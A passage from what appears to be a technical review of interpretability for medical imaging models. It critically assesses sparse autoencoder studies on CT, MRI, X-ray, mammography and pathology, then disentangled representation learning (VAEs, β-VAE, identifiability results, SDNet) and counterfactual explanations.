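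The penalty also makes feature values too low, a problem called shrinkage. For a single feature with true strength a and estimated strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Abdulaal and colleagues use a gated encoder, in which one part decides whether a feature is on and another estimates its strength, and they penalise only the first part. TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty. TopK keeps the k largest features for each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a simple one. A Matryoshka autoencoder is also trained to rebuild the output from just the first part of its feature list, which encourages broad features at the start and finer ones later.

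### A test on CT and MRI, with a random network as the control

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK on the outputs of two foundation models, which are large networks meant for many tasks. BiomedParse specialises in biomedical images, while DINOv3 is a general-purpose model. They used an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random parameters as a control. The data comprised 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They tried 32 settings for each model and kept three of the ten institutions for testing.

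| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed (R²) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC on anatomy tasks, original output | 0.907 | 0.912 | not given |
| AUC on anatomy tasks, sparse features | about 0.82 at best | about 0.85 at best | 0.606–0.651 |
| Share of original AUC kept by ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% | not given |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

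The random network's best reconstruction was better than any for DINOv3, yet its features identified anatomy poorly. An untrained network still gives similar outputs for similar images, so an autoencoder has regularities to compress, but they carry little meaning. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features represent anything a doctor would recognise.

The 87.8% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80, but random guessing would already achieve 55% of the original AUC. Measured as improvement over guessing, ten features keep about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3, which is still a lot given that they replace more than a thousand numbers.

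#### The monosemanticity score

Wesp and colleagues score a feature f by multiplying its coherence by its specificity:

M(f) = C(f) · S(f)

The score has two parts, C and S, both computed from the organs visible in the ten images that activate the feature most. C is the average overlap between pairs of images, where overlap is the number of organs visible in both images divided by the number visible in either. S is 1 − H/log 121, where 121 is the number of possible organ labels and H is the entropy of the organ counts, which measures how widely they are spread across the labels. If all ten images show only the liver, C, S and the score are all 1.

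Suppose five of the images show only the liver and five only the brain. Of the 45 pairs, 20 match, so C = 0.44. With S = 0.86, the score is 0.38. Now suppose all ten images show the same level of the abdomen, with the same 20 labelled structures. C is 1 and S is 0.38, so the score is again 0.38. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature that mixes two organs from one that responds consistently to a crowded part of the body. It also counts only organs, so a feature that responded to every MRI scan and no CT scan would probably score badly.

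The figures in the table are averages over the ten best features for each setting. DINOv3 scored well above the random network in every setting. Wesp and colleagues say BiomedParse did too, but its range overlaps with the random network's, and only its better settings scored clearly higher.

#### Automated names

To name the features without experts, the team used MedGemma in two separate roles.

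1. Take the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores.
2. For each one, pick the five least similar images among its top 20.
3. Give MedGemma these images, with data about the scan and the patient, and ask it to describe the shared concept.
4. Give a second copy of MedGemma the same images and five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and ask it to rank them.

The judge put the right description first for 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features, where guessing would give 20. This shows that the descriptions differ from one another and fit the five images each was based on. They may not fit the feature's other images, because the judge saw only those same five. The task is also easy when the wrong descriptions concern another part of the body.

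Wesp and colleagues also searched for "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", using a language model to choose the features whose descriptions matched. The search returned abdominal CT slices with DINOv3 features but chest images with BiomedParse features.

No expert checked the names, and the scans cover only normal anatomy. The study is good evidence that sparse features can represent organs and types of scan. It doesn't show whether they can separate a tumour from the tissue around it, which is a harder question.

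### Chest X-rays: naming features and writing reports

MedSAE studies disease by applying an autoencoder with 8,192 features to MedCLIP's 512 units. To see how specific each feature was, the team measured its correlation with 14 findings and calculated the entropy of those correlations. The average was 2.25 bits for the sparse features and 2.38 for the original units. This is a small improvement, equivalent to a typical feature being spread over 4.8 findings instead of 5.2.

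MedGemma then named each feature and tried to pick out the images that activated it from a mixture of 30 that did and 30 that didn't. This is a better test than ranking descriptions for the same five images. For the sparse features, 21 different descriptions had an accuracy above 70%, compared with 2 for MedCLIP's own units. But there were far more features than units. About 30% of the features were never active, and 21 is roughly 0.4% of the remaining 5,700 or so, about the same share as for MedCLIP's units. The 21 excludes repeated descriptions, and the full distribution of accuracies favours the sparse features, but their advantage is smaller than the 21-to-2 ratio. Accuracy fell when the team shuffled the names between features, so the names carry some information.

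Several of the best features still look mixed. One feature's name combines a pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and another combines a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs. An autoencoder is unlikely to separate a disease from a treatment that nearly always appears with it. MedGemma generated the names, and no radiologist reviewed them.

Abdulaal and colleagues used sparse features to generate whole radiology reports. Their system, SAE-Rad, converts the 768-number output of an X-ray network into 49,152 features, of which an average of 13.6 are active for each image. To describe a feature, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarizes what the radiologists' reports for the ten images that activate it most strongly have in common. For a new X-ray, Claude combines the descriptions of the active features into a report. Some features represent very specific things, such as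 piercings, deep brain stimulators and inverted brightness.

On RadFact, a measure that checks each sentence against the radiologist's report, SAE-Rad scored 37.2. CheXagent, a much larger model, scored 36.9, and copying the report of the most similar training X-ray scored 30.0. The best system at the time, MAIRA-2, scored 50.4. One radiologist also reviewed reports for ten X-rays from three of these sources:

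| Source of the report | Sentences changed or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 45 of 59 | 3 |
| CheXagent | 52 of 62 | 8 |
| Most similar training X-ray | 35 of 44 | 5 |

With ten X-rays and one reader, these differences could easily be chance, and the radiologist changed most of the sentences from every source.

Abdulaal and colleagues call their approach "verifiably faithful" to the image network. That is true of the features, which come directly from the network's output, but Claude writes the descriptions. In one published example, five of a feature's ten reports mention an abnormal aorta, and two mention no abnormality of either the heart or the aorta. Claude described the feature as an enlarged heart "in conjunction with" aortic abnormalities. Any X-ray that activates the feature could get a report of an abnormal aorta, even if its aorta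 looks normal.

Changing a feature and looking at the result is a more direct check. The team trained an image generator to draw an X-ray from the network's output, then turned the "pacemaker" and "enlarged heart" features up and down. The pacemaker appeared and disappeared, and the heart grew and shrank, with little change elsewhere. This supports those two names, but the team had picked both features by looking at their top images.

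### Mammograms and prostate biopsies

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) applied an autoencoder with 16,384 features to Mammo-CLIP, the mammography model from Salahuddin and colleagues' study. Keeping only the ten most active features for each class nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, and removing more than ten made it drop sharply. So a few features carry most of the information about a finding, much as a few units did for ski resorts in Bau and colleagues' work.

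The features didn't match the radiologists' outlines very well. Nakka drew boxes around each feature's strongest responses and scored them as detections from 0 to 1, with an IoU threshold of 0.25. The best of the top ten features reached 0.278 for suspicious calcifications and 0.316 for masses, and several scored close to zero. The scores don't support Nakka's description of the calcification features as well aligned and the mass features as weakly aligned, because the four most active mass features all scored higher than any calcification feature.

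One of the features was active in the background of the image, whether or not the image contained calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on something irrelevant. That may be right, but a feature that is equally active in images with and without calcifications adds about the same amount to every score, so it can't separate the two groups by itself. Removing the feature would test whether the model relies on it. *Mammo-FM* (2025) ranks the features of another mammography model by their Shapley values, which divide a predicted cancer risk among the features. The ranking helps to decide which features to inspect first, but it doesn't show what they represent.

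The most thorough removal experiment comes from pathology. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, in patterns numbered 3 to 5. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsy slides. They continued its training on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. This tied 69 features to six structures. Because the names helped shape the features, the method is close to training a model with separated factors from the start.

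A second network graded the tissue from all 2,048 features. The team removed the named features for each pattern and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named features in number and in how often they were active.

| Pattern | Change after removing named features | Range after removing random sets |
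|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The comparison with random sets doesn't prove on its own that the names are specific, because those sets may have included many features for healthy tissue. But removing the features for pattern 3 also raised the number of areas assigned to pattern 4 by 52%, which is hard to explain if the features just respond to tumour in general. The pattern 4 result shows that about half of the evidence for that pattern comes from unnamed features. Individual names also vary in quality. Of the five features named for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a gland), only one matched that structure better than any other.

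Most sparse features have no such backing. *SCALE* (2026) treats each of 12,288 features from pathology images as a candidate tissue concept, which leaves many candidates to check.

### Different runs find different features

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a network uses, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values, and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a small model, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger. Some of the features that didn't reappear were easy to interpret, so being able to name a feature doesn't mean a second run would find it.

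Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less worrying account. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of the layer's space in every run, though each run seemed to choose different directions within it.

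Paulo and Belrose report that smaller autoencoders and those with an L1 penalty, such as MedSAE, tend to be more stable, so the figures from their study may not apply to medical models. The best medical evidence on stability is from Zafeiriou and colleagues, who repeated their method seven times, including three runs with newly trained autoencoders. AUC varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six structures, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the combined map for each structure, not the individual features, so the result fits the account of Gerasimov and colleagues. The pathologists' labels also guided every run towards the same six structures, which would not happen with an autoencoder used without labels.

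### Comparison with simpler methods

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the autoencoder's own training contributes. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest on a language model's outputs. These versions did nearly as well as normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be described and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts.

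They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs reconstructed 71% of the variation, but three of them, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. Wesp and colleagues combine BatchTopK with Matryoshka, as do Zafeiriou and colleagues. The artificial data may be harder than real images, but the result is a warning for medicine, where rare findings are often the important ones. Wesp and colleagues' control doesn't test for this problem, because they randomised the network under study and not the autoencoder.

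A probe is a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, that predicts a known concept from a layer's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse features with ordinary probes on 113 text datasets. Sparse features gave no consistent advantage, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. So a developer who has labelled X-rays and wants to know whether a network represents pleural effusion should probably start with an ordinary probe. The case for sparse features is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal misleading patterns in the data.

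In pathology, the comparison is slightly more favourable. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) looked for sparse features that revealed which scanner had produced an image, then removed them before predicting whether prostate cancer would return. On four kinds of unfamiliar images, the average AUC rose from 0.614 with the original output to 0.622, but only after removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. On one of the four, the AUC fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

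Zafeiriou and colleagues trained two otherwise identical grading networks, one on sparse features and one on the original output. The sparse version was slightly worse at outlining the patterns on slides from the training hospital, with a Dice overlap score of 0.728 against 0.742. But it agreed better with the slides' overall grades, and at another hospital it was better at outlining patterns 4 and 5.

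## Training a model whose internal factors come apart

Researchers get a disentangled representation by training a network to represent each factor, such as heart size or exposure, in its own variable or group of variables. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, separates concepts only after a network has been trained.

### One variable per factor, or one block

Researchers haven't agreed on an exact definition of disentanglement. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2022) describes several, including one with three requirements: each variable should respond to only one factor, each factor should affect only one variable, and the variables together should keep the information about the factors. The second requirement is the least important. For example, a model that stores an angle as its sine and cosine uses two variables for one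 factor, but this wouldn't mislead anyone.

Strict disentanglement gives every factor its own variable, but much medical work uses a looser version that separates factors into blocks. Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) describe the usual arrangement in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*. One block is a set of maps that show where things are (the content), and the other is a short list of numbers for how they look (the style). In a medical scan, these correspond roughly to the patient's anatomy and the scanner's settings. Blocks are easier to obtain than single-factor variables but explain less. With an anatomy block, researchers can tell that a prediction depended on anatomy, but they may not be able to tell whether it depended on heart size or lung volume, because the block may still mix the two.

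### The variational autoencoder

Most methods for the strict version start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it compresses whole images into a few variables.

1. The encoder takes an image x and gives each variable j a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j.
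2. The software draws a value z_j = μ_j + σ_j · ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from the values z.

Training minimises

L = reconstruction error + Σ_j KL_j

The reconstruction error is the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image. KL_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for variable j is from a standard normal:

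KL_j = ½ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

If the encoder gives a variable mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, the divergence is zero, but the variable is then pure noise and the decoder learns nothing from it. To carry information, a variable needs means that differ between images or a smaller standard deviation, and both raise the divergence. So KL_j is the price of using the variable. With mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the price is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

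### Raising the price

The β-VAE multiplies this price by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

L = reconstruction error + β · Σ_j KL_j

At β = 4, the same variable adds 3.27 nats to the loss, so the model will use it only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that.

This is a serious problem for small lesions. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the decoder treats the error in each pixel as normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. An error of 0.03 in one pixel then adds 0.03² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.045 nats to the reconstruction loss. Encoding a faint lesion that brightens 50 pixels by 0.03 lowers that loss by at most 50 × 0.045 = 2.25 nats. This exceeds the 0.82-nat penalty for encoding the lesion at this precision in an ordinary VAE but not the 3.27-nat penalty in a β-VAE with β = 4, so only the ordinary VAE would gain by encoding it. Encoding a change in exposure that brightens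 all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by the same amount lowers the loss by up to about 2,260 nats, so both models would encode it.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues trained a model on pictures of white shapes on a black background and slowly raised the amount of information its code could hold. Factors entered the code one after another. At 3.1 nats, only position was correct in the reconstructed pictures. Size was also correct at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position came first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels spoils the whole reconstruction. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes models trained at β = 4 that never encoded a cube's rotation. Their reconstructions showed a cylinder instead, with the right colour and in the right place.

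Burgess and colleagues hypothesise that a large penalty separates factors because some factors improve the reconstruction more than others, so the model should store those more precisely. The encoder can only set precision separately for each variable, which favours giving each factor its own variable. If this is right, two factors that improve the reconstruction equally could stay mixed.

The separation comes at the expense of image quality. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β makes reconstruction worse while making the variables more independent for a given image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, reduced this loss by splitting the average price into three parts:

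- the information that the code holds about which image it came from
- the total correlation, which measures how far the variables depend on one another across the dataset
- the distance of each variable's overall distribution from the standard normal.

The β-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by β, so it also penalizes the information that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues multiplied only the total correlation by β, and on simple test images their model separated the factors better than the β-VAE for the same loss of reconstruction quality.

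### Measuring the separation

To compare models, Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information I(z; v) is the amount that knowing variable z tells you about factor v. For each factor, the measure takes the most informative variable, subtracts the score of the second most informative, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v), which is the most that any variable could tell. It then averages over the K factors:

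MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_best; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Suppose hearts come in four equally common sizes (2 bits of entropy) and exposures in two equally common brightness levels (1 bit).

| | Bits about heart size | Bits about brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Variable 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gap divided by entropy | (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7 | (0.8 − 0.1)/1 = 0.7 |

The MIG is 0.7. If each variable held 0.8 bits about heart size and 0.4 about brightness, both gaps would be zero, and so would the MIG.

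The MIG can also be misleadingly high when a single variable holds every factor, as *FAVAE* (2019) reports. In the example, suppose variable 1 takes a different value for each of the eight combinations of size and brightness, and variable 2 is noise. Variable 1 then determines both factors and variable 2 contains no information about either, so the MIG is a perfect 1 although the factors are completely mixed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that other measures don't always agree on which models are disentangled. The standard measures also require the true factors for many images, which clinical datasets rarely record.

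### Why images alone aren't enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can be guaranteed to find factors from unlabelled images alone, although the β-VAE had appeared to do so.

The simplest case has two factors, z₁ for heart size and z₂ for brightness, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. A generator g turns them into images. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

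u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint distribution of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent and standard normal. A second generator can undo the rotation and then apply g:

g′(u, v) = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2)

Both generators produce the same images with the same frequencies, but in the second, changing u alters both the heart and the brightness. Any method that uses only the images can't distinguish the two generators, so it has no basis for recovering z₁ and z₂ rather than u and v.

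The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. For such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f that leave their distribution unchanged while mixing them completely, so that ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j. The result holds for uniform factors as well as normal ones, but f then has to be more complicated, because a plain rotation would change the uniform distribution.

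Disentangling can still work in practice, but success depends on whether the assumptions built into the model happen to suit the data. One such assumption is that the encoder sets precision separately for each variable.

To test common assumptions about disentanglement, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, didn't identify the good models. The researchers also applied the settings that had worked best on one dataset to another. On the same measure of disentanglement, these settings matched or beat a random choice 59.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A hospital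 with no record of the true factors would therefore struggle to tell a good training run from a bad one.

### Adding information

Liu and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires at least one of supervision, prior assumptions about the factors, or constraints in the network's design.

Labels are the most direct form of supervision, and they can be weak. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2019) used only labels for whether two examples were similar in one factor, and these substantially improved the separation of factors.

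Paired images can help a model separate factors without any labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs that share some factors but not others. Suppose two X-rays differ only in heart size. One variable changes between them in a correct code, but both u and v change in the rotated code. The pair then appears to share nothing, which rules out the rotated code. The proof assumes unlimited data, a smooth and reversible generator, and a known number of changed factors. The pairs must also vary enough that, for each factor, there can be two pairs whose sets of shared factors overlap only in that factor.

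Their training method drops the assumption that the number of changes is known. For each pair, it calculates how far each variable's distribution moves between the two images, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest movement. If four variables move by 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55. The method treats the third variable as changed and replaces each of the others with its average over the two images, so that both images share the same values for them. In a study of over 15,000 models, pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably on several simple benchmarks. Repeated X-rays of one patient would be natural medical pairs, since the anatomy stays much the same while the position and exposure change.

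A third option is to use an auxiliary variable, which is something recorded with each image, such as a class label or a time. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) requires the factors to be independent for each value of this variable, with distributions that change from one value to the next. Suppose the variance of heart size is 1 in younger patients and 4 in older ones, while the variance of brightness is 1 in both groups. The 45-degree rotation doesn't change the younger group's distribution. In the older group, u and v have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are not independent and the rotated code fails the requirement. But if age changed only the average heart size, u and v would still be independent within each group, and age wouldn't rule out the rotation. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component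 Analysis* (2026), such guarantees hold only as the number of samples tends to infinity, so a developer can't use them to work out how many scans to collect.

### When factors go together

Factors in patients are often correlated, not independent as assumed so far, because many diseases become more common with age. This is a worse problem for a VAE than the theorem suggests, because a code that mixes correlated factors fits the data better than the correct one, whereas with independent factors the correct code is one of many that fit equally well.

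Suppose age and disease severity are both scaled to variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. A VAE is trained to represent data with independent variables, which age and severity are not. But their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.8, their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. If age and severity are jointly normal, the sum and difference are also independent. Training therefore favors one variable for "older and sicker" and another for "sicker than expected at this age". *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent variables, any model that fits the data perfectly must mix the factors.

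They found the same pattern in practice when they trained 180 models on pictures of simple objects, with object size made to correlate strongly with viewing angle. Their entanglement score, which rises as two factors become harder to separate, was 0.38 for this pair and typically 0.09 for the others. Without the correlation, it was 0.08. Measures averaged over all the factors didn't reveal the problem, so a model could score well overall and still mix age with disease.

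Correcting the finished models with 100 labelled examples lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on paired images often separated the factors completely. Age and disease may be harder to separate. Patients are always older at a follow-up scan, so if their disease has always advanced too, pairs of scans can't separate the two. Using age as an auxiliary variable might help, since the factors then need to be independent only within each age group.

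Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network on chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion and the patient's sex, with a separate block for each. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one, then tested on images where 95% showed the opposite combinations. As remedies, they compared rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations during training, with a dependence penalty, which raises the loss when one block contains information about the other. They also checked whether the effusion block contained information about sex by trying to predict sex from it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

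| Training | AUC for effusion, pattern reversed | Sex predicted from the effusion block |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 52% |

Without a correction, the network did slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing fixed nearly all of this, and adding a penalty made no clear difference to the AUC. But the penalty did make the effusion block represent effusion more accurately, which matters if a doctor reads it as evidence of effusion. On retinal scans with an artificial image pattern as the shortcut, adding the penalty to rebalancing also raised the diagnostic AUC from 0.90 to 0.98.

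The distance-correlation penalty may have failed on its own partly because it conflicts with the task. If effusion and sex go together in 95% of the training images, two blocks that predict them well can't be independent. This conflict can't be the only reason, because the mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing.

### Separating anatomy from appearance in heart scans

In *Disentangled representation learning in cardiac image analysis*, Chartsias, Joyce and colleagues (2019) relied mainly on the network's design to separate the model's internal factors. Their model, SDNet, splits a slice of a heart scan into an anatomy block and an appearance block, then rebuilds the slice from both.

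The anatomy block is a stack of maps, usually eight, each as large as the image. Every pixel has the value 1 in exactly one map and 0 in the rest, so the maps can record where a structure is but not how bright it is. When the team removed this restriction, the maps encoded grey levels and the decoder could rebuild the image without the appearance block.

The appearance block is a list of eight numbers from a VAE encoder. The decoder uses them only to rescale its activation maps, replacing each map F with a · F + b, where a and b are the same at every position. Changing the eight numbers can therefore brighten all the heart muscle but can't add anything in a particular place.

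A third network turns the anatomy maps into outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle, and learns from outlines drawn by experts. For scans without outlines, a discriminator network penalises predictions that don't look like real outlines. The loss gives these two outline terms a weight of 10, the reconstruction a weight of 1 and the VAE's divergence a weight of 0.01. So the separation probably comes much more from the architecture and the expert outlines than from the kind of divergence penalty a β-VAE uses.

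Chartsias and colleagues tested SDNet on magnetic resonance (MR) scans from 100 patients, with 1,200 unlabelled images and varying numbers of labelled ones. They compared it with a standard outlining network called a U-Net, trained only on the labelled images, and with a version of SDNet that had the discriminator but no reconstruction. The Dice score is twice the area shared by two outlined regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

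| Share of labels used | U-Net | Discriminator, no reconstruction | SDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 6% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.5% (one patient) | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

With one labelled patient, SDNet did far better than the U-Net. The U-Net's average of 0.21 is odd because it is below its scores for the three separate structures, which were 0.26 to 0.35, but those are also very low. Most of SDNet's advantage disappears when it is compared with the middle column, which suggests that splitting and rebuilding the image added about 0.06. On a second, smaller dataset with one labelled subject, SDNet scored 0.79 and the version without reconstruction scored 0.75, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

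Separating anatomy from appearance also let the model learn from two types of scan. When trained on computed tomography (CT) scans from a single patient, it had a Dice score of 0.23 on CT. Adding magnetic resonance (MR) scans raised the score to between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the number added. This is good evidence that the anatomy maps carry over between the two types of scan.

The team then checked what each block contained. A simple classifier identified a scan as MR or CT from the eight appearance numbers with 92% accuracy. The best single number alone gave 82%, so one variable captured much, but not all, of the difference between MR and CT. When they combined the anatomy maps of an MR scan with the appearance numbers of a CT scan, the decoder produced an image of the same heart in the style of a CT.

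These tests show that the appearance block contains the scan type, but they don't show that the anatomy block lacks it. Chartsias and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier could also detect the scan type from the anatomy maps, but argue that it would be using systematic differences between the scans, not appearance stored in the maps. They don't report how accurate such a classifier would be. Müller and Berens ran this kind of test in both directions, which would have been useful here.

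The anatomy maps are also only partly interpretable. The structures that experts had outlined mostly got clear maps of their own, while the rest of the body was spread over the remaining maps in no particular order. A scar in the heart muscle would have to appear in one of those remaining maps, since the appearance numbers can't represent something at a specific location, and the training wouldn't label that map.

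### What medicine has used it for

SDNet was designed to outline hearts with fewer labels, and much of the other medical work also has practical aims. Those listed by Fragemann and colleagues include making synthetic datasets that protect patients' privacy, filling in missing data, and predicting what another type of scan would look like, which could spare a patient the radiation from that scan. They also hope that readable codes will reveal patterns related to genes or outcomes.

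Recent work mostly continues in this direction. *Multimodal Medical Endoscopic Image Analysis via Progressive Disentangle-aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites uses of disentanglement in outlining tumours, combining several types of image, and adapting a model to scans from a new source. *TARDis* (2025) separates factors so that a model can outline and classify tumours when some of the usual scans are missing. *MeDUET* (2026) makes separating content from style a goal of general pretraining on 3D scans, then uses the resulting codes to generate and analyse images.

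*Disentangled Learning Improves Implicit Neural Representations for Medical Reconstruction* (2026) uses a different split to rebuild images from scanner data. One part of its model learns what brain scans have in common, and another learns what is particular to each subject. In a published example, a haemorrhage appears in the subject-specific part. That is sensible, and better than a β-VAE might manage, but a radiologist would still have to recognise the haemorrhage, because the same part also holds everything else that sets the subject apart from the others.

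## Using separated factors to explain a diagnosis

Once a model has separate factors, a developer can change one, redraw the image and see how the prediction changes. The redrawn image, called a counterfactual image, shows what would have changed the model's output. For example, it can show that a larger heart raises the predicted probability of disease, whereas a heat map can only mark the heart.

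### The procedure

1. Train an encoder and a decoder that represent each image as a short list of factors.
2. Predict the diagnosis from the factors, or link the factors to a classifier that already exists.
3. Rank the factors by how much each one contributes to the output.
4. Raise or lower one factor, keep the others fixed, and redraw the image.
5. Show experts the redrawn images and ask them what changed.

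The choice in step 2 affects what an explanation can miss. If a model predicts from the factors alone, nothing outside them can influence the diagnosis. An existing classifier uses the whole image, so it may depend on something the factors leave out.

For step 3, suppose a model's score is 3 × heart size + 1 × exposure, and both factors average zero across patients. A patient with a heart size of 2 and an exposure of −1 has contributions of 6 and −1, which put the score 5 above average. Most models aren't this simple, so researchers use methods such as expected gradients. This extends the integrated gradients that Khakzar and colleagues used, by comparing the patient with many others instead of with zero:

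a_j = average of (z_j − z′_j) · ∂f(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂z_j

Here z holds the patient's factors, z′ holds those of another patient chosen at random, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The contributions a_j add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

### Predicting from ten factors

Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, built models that predict from the factors alone. They first trained a variational autoencoder without labels, using the total-correlation penalty of Chen and colleagues to disentangle its ten variables. They then froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the label from those variables.

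They calculate contributions along three paths:

- from the image to the prediction, which gives an ordinary heat map
- from the factors to the prediction, which ranks the ten factors
- from the image to a single factor, which shows the pixels that set its value.

The last path helps check whether a factor is named correctly. If a factor seems to control the outer layer of the retina, its heat map should fall on that layer.

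Klein and colleagues first tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, where they knew the shortcut was colour. In one dataset, each of three digits always had its own colour. In two others, 5% and 20% of the images were exceptions. All the models were 100% accurate on new images with the same pattern as their training data. The model trained without exceptions based its predictions almost entirely on one factor. The models trained with exceptions used more factors and were more accurate on test images that broke the pattern.

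So the method can show that a model relies on very few factors. But the single factor contained both the digit's shape and its colour, because nothing in the training images separated them. Someone who didn't already know about the shortcut couldn't have told from this factor whether the model used shape or colour.

#### Retinal scans and skin lesions

The first medical dataset contained cross-sections of the retina from healthy people and from patients with one of three diseases. Many of these scans have a trimmed edge that looks much the same across a patient's scans, so a model could use it to recognise patients instead of disease. For one healthy scan, a heat map marked the outer retinal layer and also the top and bottom of the image, which suggested that the model was using the trimmed edges.

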